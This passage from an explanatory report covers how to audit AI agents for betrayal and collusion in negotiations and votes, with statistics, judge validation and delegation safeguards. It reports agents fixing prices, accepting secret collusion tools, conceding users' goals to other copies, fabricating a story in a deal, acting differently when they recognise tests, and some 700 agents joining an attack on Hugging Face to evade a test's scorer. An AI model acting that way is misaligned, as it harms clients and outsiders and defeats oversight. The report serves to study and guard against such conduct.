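Useful measurements include which agents follow which others, which an agreement graph can show, and which agents get left out. In a group of five where three votes win, each agent would be outside 40 percent of the three-vote majorities by chance. If one agent is outside 80 percent of them over many games, the others may be voting as a bloc, or that agent may have different preferences.

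The third measurement, changing the agents' interests partway through, helps to show whether shared interests hold a bloc together. Suppose A and B vote together in nine rounds out of ten while they want the same outcome, and the auditor then changes the payoffs so that they want opposite outcomes. If they now vote together in only one or two rounds out of ten, they were following their interests. If they still vote together in eight, something else holds the bloc together, perhaps a label, an old promise or habit.

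The test group should also be as large as the one the agent will join. Willis and colleagues tested groups of 4 to 256 agents with every mix of selfish and collective strategies. They then simulated users who copy whichever strategies earn the most. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and left everyone worse off.

### Step 5: Run enough games

Suppose an agent betrays an ally in 10 of 50 games, or 20 percent. The margin of error, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is about

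$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{50}}\approx 0.11,$$

or 11 percentage points. The true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 31 percent.

Comparisons need more games. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20 and 10 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the auditor needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.2\times 0.8+0.1\times 0.9)}{(0.2-0.1)^2}=196$$

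games in each condition. An auditor who runs all six counterfactual tests should use a stricter threshold for each, because six tests give chance six opportunities to produce a false alarm. Dividing the 5 percent equally among them raises the number to about 300.

An agent that betrays no allies during an audit may still do so later. If it betrayed an ally in 1 percent of games, the chance of seeing no betrayals in 300 games would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So 300 games without a betrayal make rates well above 1 percent unlikely but can't rule out a rate near 1 percent, which would mean betrayals in about 100 of every 10,000 games.

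These calculations count each game once, rather than each agent or round, because agents in one game respond to the same events and to each other. In the office simulation, for example, Alice's agent can get its way only if Carol's gives in. Copies of one model are also alike to begin with. When Anthropic had 30 agents start work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

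A standard correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of observations per game and *ρ* is the correlation between two observations from the same game. Shi and colleagues have 1,000 observations in each condition, from 20 games with five agents and ten rounds each, so *m* is 50. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 1,000 observations are equivalent to about 170 independent ones (1,000/5.9). If everyone in a game always did the same thing, they would be equivalent to only 20. The simplest safe approach is to calculate one betrayal rate per game and compare games.

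The cost of running many games need not prevent such an audit. At 2025 prices, Duffy and colleagues paid between $15 and $250 for 20 games of Diplomacy, depending on the model. At those rates, 300 games in each of seven conditions (the unchanged game and six variations) would cost roughly $1,600 to $26,000. They replayed a single moment 120 times for less than $10, but those replays only show how a model behaves in that position.

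### Step 6: Check automated judges against people

Thousands of transcripts are too many for an auditor to read, so another model usually has to judge which promises were broken. Even a good judge can greatly overestimate betrayal when it is rare. Suppose the judge catches 90 percent of broken promises and wrongly flags 5 percent of kept ones. If agents break 20 percent of their promises, it will flag 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22 percent, which is close to the true rate. If they break only 2 percent, it will flag 6.7 percent, and nearly three quarters of those flags will be false.

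People should therefore label random samples of both the promises the judge flagged and those it didn't, without seeing its verdict or the model's name. The auditor can use these labels to calculate both error rates and correct the result. In this example, subtracting 0.05 from the reported rate and dividing by 0.85 gives the true rate.

Taraz and colleagues checked their judges more carefully than most. They ran the deception judges three times and took the majority verdict, and a person reviewed every statement labelled false or misleading. The human review removes false alarms but doesn't show how many cases the judges missed, and Taraz and colleagues think the judges did miss some.

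For the test with the 4 p.m. appointment, a person and the judge answered five questions about each of 17 runs and agreed on all 85 answers. This result is good but weaker than it looks, because one question, whether anyone had pressed Alice to take the job or justify refusing it, had the same answer in every run. Also, with only 17 runs, a judge that made a mistake in 16 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of making none.

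Simple programs need checking as well. Albayaydh and Zhao used one to decide whether free-form negotiations had ended in a deal, and it reported that three of 30 had not. When they read the three transcripts, two were clear agreements. In one of these, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms, while the program looked for it on a line of its own. They couldn't calculate how good the two deals were, because the log didn't record what the goods were worth to each side.

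### Step 7: Allow for models that recognise a test

Models often suspect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. In the PIMMUR audit, recent models recognised published experiments about two thirds of the time. Some models in the office simulation also showed substantial awareness that they were being evaluated, even though they had working tools and colleagues who replied. Taraz and colleagues found that this awareness didn't suppress deception, which makes their results more credible, but it might suppress deception in other settings.

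Models can also mistake reality for a test. Taraz and colleagues cite an incident report by the UK government's AI Security Institute about agents that reached the real internet during a security test in July 2026. The agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people.

Recognising a test can also distort comparisons between models. If a new model broke fewer promises than its predecessor, but its outputs stated more often that it was in a test, the improvement might be due to better judgement, recognition of the test or both.

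An auditor should record every sign that an agent recognises it is being tested, and report betrayal rates with and without such signs. This comparison can't establish that recognition changes behaviour, because an odd turn of events could make an agent both suspicious and more likely to break a promise. A better test presents the same incentives once as an obvious game and once as ordinary work. If the betrayal rates differ, the realistic version is the better guide to how the agent will behave in real use. An auditor still can't be certain that the agent believed the realistic version, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it, and some developers don't show their models' full reasoning.

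### What existing evaluations cover

Several evaluations cover parts of this procedure:

| Evaluation | Steps covered, at least in part | Main gap for auditing alliances |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Group outcomes (4); 120 or 400 runs per model in two of the tests (5) | Doesn't sort broken promises |
| Willis and colleagues | Different mixes of agents (2), wording (3), group welfare (4), 200 runs per mix (5) | Agents can't communicate |
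| Shi and colleagues | Plans, promises and actions (1), seats and opponents (2) | 20 games per condition |
| Taraz and colleagues | Excuses (1), control runs (3), human checks (6), test recognition (7) | One scenario, with 10 runs per model and setting |

All four are research projects, and none sets a standard that a developer could pass or fail. The Cooperative AI Foundation and a research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute helped fund Shi and colleagues' repeated games.

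Willis and colleagues also suggest a check that the seven steps lack. Their models describe a strategy in plain language and then write it as a program, so developers can read and test it before anyone uses it. This works because their agents only choose between two moves. An agent that negotiates in free text has no such program. An auditor could instead ask the agent in advance when it would leave an ally, then compare its answer with the log of promises.

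## What must be shown before agents negotiate or vote for real people?

Agents already close contracts for large companies, and one has a seat with a vote on the board of a national investment fund. How much they may decide alone varies, and four levels of delegation are worth separating:

- **Advice.** The agent recommends something and a person decides.
- **Drafting.** The agent writes a text that people accept, change or reject.
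- **Bargaining within limits.** The agent trades offers inside a range set by its principal, the person or body it acts for, and a person approves the result.
- **Binding commitment.** The agent closes the deal or casts the vote itself.

### What agents may decide today

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI to negotiate more supplier deals than a human team could handle, and the terms are binding, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). The deals may be fairly minor. An early Fox Business report, *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, says Walmart's chatbot handled only smaller contracts, for equipment the company uses rather than products it sells.

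*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the best-documented case, a market among Anthropic's own staff. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. Nobody could step in or approve a deal, and Anthropic says it doesn't think people should use agents this way in the real world. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that, before launching negotiating agents of its own, Anthropic is asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

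Public roles sound grander but may involve less power. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that it had made an AI system called SKAI a voting director. SKAI draws on regulations and on the board's decisions since 2008. One vote changes the outcome only when the other directors are almost evenly split, so SKAI may rarely decide anything.

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella a minister in 2025. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella is to oversee the writing of technical specifications and the evaluation of bids for public contracts, in a system the government has yet to build. People will still make the decisions, which puts Diella at the level of advice and drafting, although whoever evaluates the bids can strongly influence who wins.

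### What changes outside a simulation

An agent that loses Trieste in a game of Diplomacy harms nobody, but an agent acting for a real person can make mistakes that affect that person. In Project Deal, one agent bought its client a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another made up a story about having just moved into a new home while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with a dog. The made-up story was harmless, but an invented fact in a contract negotiation could expose the client to a legal claim.

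Under current US law, AI agents may be able to enter transactions but can't be held legally responsible for their mistakes, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). The legal scholar Deborah DeMott argues that an AI agent, however independently it operates, is a tool that a developer makes and a user deploys, not an agent in the legal sense. Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) endorses this view. If courts agree, a client probably couldn't escape a bad contract by arguing that the software exceeded its authority. Delaware has proposed a new type of company designed for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026), but this would help a wronged partner only if the company had money of its own.

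Reputations also outlast a single game. PYMNTS describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which opponents routinely walked away from an agent built only to win, while warm agents did better. But another successful agent tricked its opponents into revealing their private positions, so an agent that is easily manipulated may give away its client's secrets.

Finally, many copies of one model may act at once. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, one run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. A model can also affect a vote without having a seat, by giving several voters the same advice. If five of eight directors ask the same model how to vote and it gives them all the same answer, it may have created a majority.

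### Clients may not notice a bad deal

Anthropic ran Project Deal four times in parallel, and only one run counted. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was 12 or 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

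Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06, where 4 is the middle of a seven-point scale). Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. The stakes were low, and people may pay more attention when they sell a house. Still, this finding is a serious problem for relying on human approval as a safeguard, because clients who can't recognise a bad deal will approve it.

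Telling the agent to bargain harder may not help either. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no detectable effect on prices or sales after accounting for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. But in Cooperate to Compete, players told to make ambitious demands seemed to win more often, so the effect probably depends on the setting.

### Three clients, one model

In the run of Project Deal that counted, Opus represented everyone, so nobody had a weaker agent than anyone else. But copies of one model might bargain less hard against each other.

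Suppose three firms, A, B and C, want to share a depot that costs $90,000 a year, and copies of one model negotiate for them. After two messages each, the agents agree that every firm will pay $30,000. Only the firms know what a depot of their own would cost.

| Firm | Cost of its own depot | Equal shares | Saving | Shares that give equal savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
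| B | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| C | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

The deal leaves no firm worse off and looks fair, but C gains nothing, and its agent could have refused to join without a discount.

The speed of the agreement is little evidence of how much the agents considered, because copies of a model may reason alike and so need few words. In an incident described below, METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, found that agents immediately understood messages that seemed to lack necessary context. The transcript may therefore not show how much the agents considered, even if every message is in plain English.

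C's agent may also have had several reasons for agreeing. It may like equal splits, it may be a poor negotiator, or it may favour its own kind. An auditor who knows all three firms' private costs could rerun the talks to find out:

- **Change C's alternative.** If C could get its own depot for $25,000, paying $30,000 would leave it worse off. An agent that still agrees isn't representing its client.
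- **Change the other agents.** The auditor could have a different model represent A and B, and compare C's opening demand in the two versions. If C's agent asks for more when it faces strangers, it is going easy on copies of itself. The opening demand is the best thing to compare, because later ones also depend on how the others bargain.
- **Change only the label.** If C's agent asks for less when it merely believes that the others are copies, the label is enough to cause the problem.
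- **Check who else pays.** If the agents also agreed that all three firms would raise their delivery fees, every client might be pleased, and their customers would bear the cost.

If C's agent passes the first three tests but still accepts equal shares, the more likely explanation is habit or poor bargaining, and C would still need a better agent.

An experiment by Anthropic shows how copies of a model can settle a conflict against their users' interests. Three copies of a Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first they sabotaged each other, but with Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several of these runs, the agents held a contest over which version performed best, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

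A contest may have been a sensible solution, since the three orders were incompatible. But the users hadn't agreed to it, and an agent that can't carry out its instructions should ask its principal before conceding.

### Cooperation that nobody asked for

Agents may also form a bloc against outsiders. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers traded in an eight-round auction. The agents could message each other but didn't have to, and their prompts never mentioned coordination. Sellers often used the chat to agree on minimum prices or to take turns winning. OpenAI's o3 scored each game for illegal conduct from 0 to 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4, with 51 percent for o3 itself and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.

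The quoted messages show that some sellers almost certainly fixed prices, but how often this happened is less certain because the score also covers private deals between a buyer and a seller. In one game that scored 9, a Claude seller agreed to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52, the midpoint. That bypasses the auction, but it isn't a cartel of sellers. The prompts also told agents to maximise profit and said that another system was responsible for risk checks, which may have made the agents less careful. An obvious next test, which the study proposes, is to add an explicit ban on coordinating prices.

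Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would accept secret tools for colluding when they were free to refuse. In two four-player games, they offered an agent either a secret channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the two of them. They told the agent that the tool was unfair to the others. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all 100 offers of each tool.

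When the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, those two models often accepted as well:

| Model | Secret channel, called unfair | Secret channel, neutral wording | Secret hints, called unfair | Secret hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model that refuses an offer described as unfair may still accept the same tool under another description. They are right, and this matters because nobody selling a collusive tool would advertise it as unfair. But accepting a neutral offer is weaker evidence of bad intent than accepting one described as unfair, since private conversations are normal in many negotiations. Claude also refused tools that were openly available to every player, so its refusals didn't depend only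 on fairness.

To form an alliance, an agent had to accept a tool and its chosen partner had to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints but chose Claude as its partner 97 percent of the time, and Claude always refused, so only 3 percent of those offers led to an alliance. One agent that refuses can block much of the collusion, at least when the others keep choosing it. When GPT-4.1 was not told to maximise survival and points, it accepted the hints only 14 percent of the time, though it still always accepted the channel.

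The largest case occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills in which agents worked separately. One agent decided that its task was impossible and found a way to leave messages where others could read them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They mainly hoped to learn how to cheat on the test without being caught by its scoring system.

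METR, which investigated with Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the board's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some agents coordinated the work and assigned it to others. Others recruited agents for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks.

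An agent that gives up its own task for other agents would be a poor representative for a client. The sacrifice may have been small, though, since recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and some agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Most of the agents also ran on one internal OpenAI model, so the 90 percent figure may not apply to others. OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered, and METR classified much of the data using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Even so, the incident shows that keeping agents in separate environments doesn't guarantee they will act independently.

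### Is delegation worth it?

The best argument for delegation is that most people don't have a skilled negotiator. A small supplier often has to accept whatever a large customer offers, because neither side has time to discuss a minor contract. Fox Business reported that Walmart's chatbot closed such deals in days instead of weeks, and that about 75 percent of suppliers preferred it to a person. In Project Deal, an agent needed only a short interview to search more than 500 listings and haggle over several items, and 46 percent of those asked said they would pay for such a service. Cooperate to Compete showed that people aren't perfectly reliable partners either.

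The best argument against it is that the usual safeguards depend on someone noticing a problem. A client with a weak agent may be satisfied with a bad deal, and customers may never learn that sellers' agents fixed the price. A flaw in a widely used model can also affect thousands of negotiations at once, whereas a human negotiator's mistake usually affects only one. If every agent makes the same concession, the resulting price will come to look normal.

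Both arguments seem right, and which one matters more depends on the deal. An unnoticed loss of 12 percent on a used bike may be acceptable in exchange for not having to haggle, but it would not be on a pension or a public contract.

### What each level would need

The more authority an agent has, the more evidence is needed, because fewer people can catch its mistakes before they have consequences. Each level in the table below must also meet the requirements of the levels above it.

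| Level | Evidence | Limits | Disclosure | Human approval | Way to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The advice changes when the client's interests change | No contact with other parties | Which model gives the advice, and who else in the talks uses it | A person makes every decision | Ignore the advice |
| Drafting | No party gains just because its model wrote the draft | The agent can't declare an agreement | The source of each clause | Every party approves the text | Reopen the text before signing |
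| Bargaining within limits | Good results against people, other models and copies | Software enforces prices and topics | Other parties know they are dealing with an agent | The client sees comparable deals before approving | Withdraw before signing |
| Binding commitment | Low rates of broken promises and collusion in groups of realistic size | A cap on each deal and on the total | Full logs for independent investigators | A person approves large or unusual deals | A cancellation period, and someone able to pay for losses |

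The kind of audit already described could supply most of the evidence. The limits should not depend on the model's own judgement. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that A2A, a common standard for communication between agents, delivers messages without checking whether a bargain is fair or efficient. They put a program between the agents that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it, which made the results more consistent. Such a program can easily block an offer above $40,000, but it would have trouble detecting whether an agent gave in because it was talking to a copy of itself.

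The cap on the total matters because small commitments add up. An agent that may sign contracts of up to $1,000 can commit its principal to $10 million by signing 10,000 of them.

Votes need a separate rule because a board can't easily take back a decision that others have acted on. A simple one would be to count every vote with and without the agent's, and have the human directors decide the matter themselves if the results differ. This wouldn't show whether the directors were all following the same model's advice, so they would also have to disclose which model they consulted.

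When something goes wrong, investigators need to know whether the agents worked together. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to cover whether copies of a model colluded and whether training caused the behaviour. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. A client whose agent made a bad deal would need similar records from every agent in the negotiation, including the other side's.

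Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act doesn't expressly require tests of groups of agents, but a voluntary code of practice lists collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies developers should consider. A developer could reasonably conclude that it has to test for collusion. These duties don't fall on a company that merely sends an agent to negotiate, even though that company decides how many copies to use, what they may agree to and whom they deal with.
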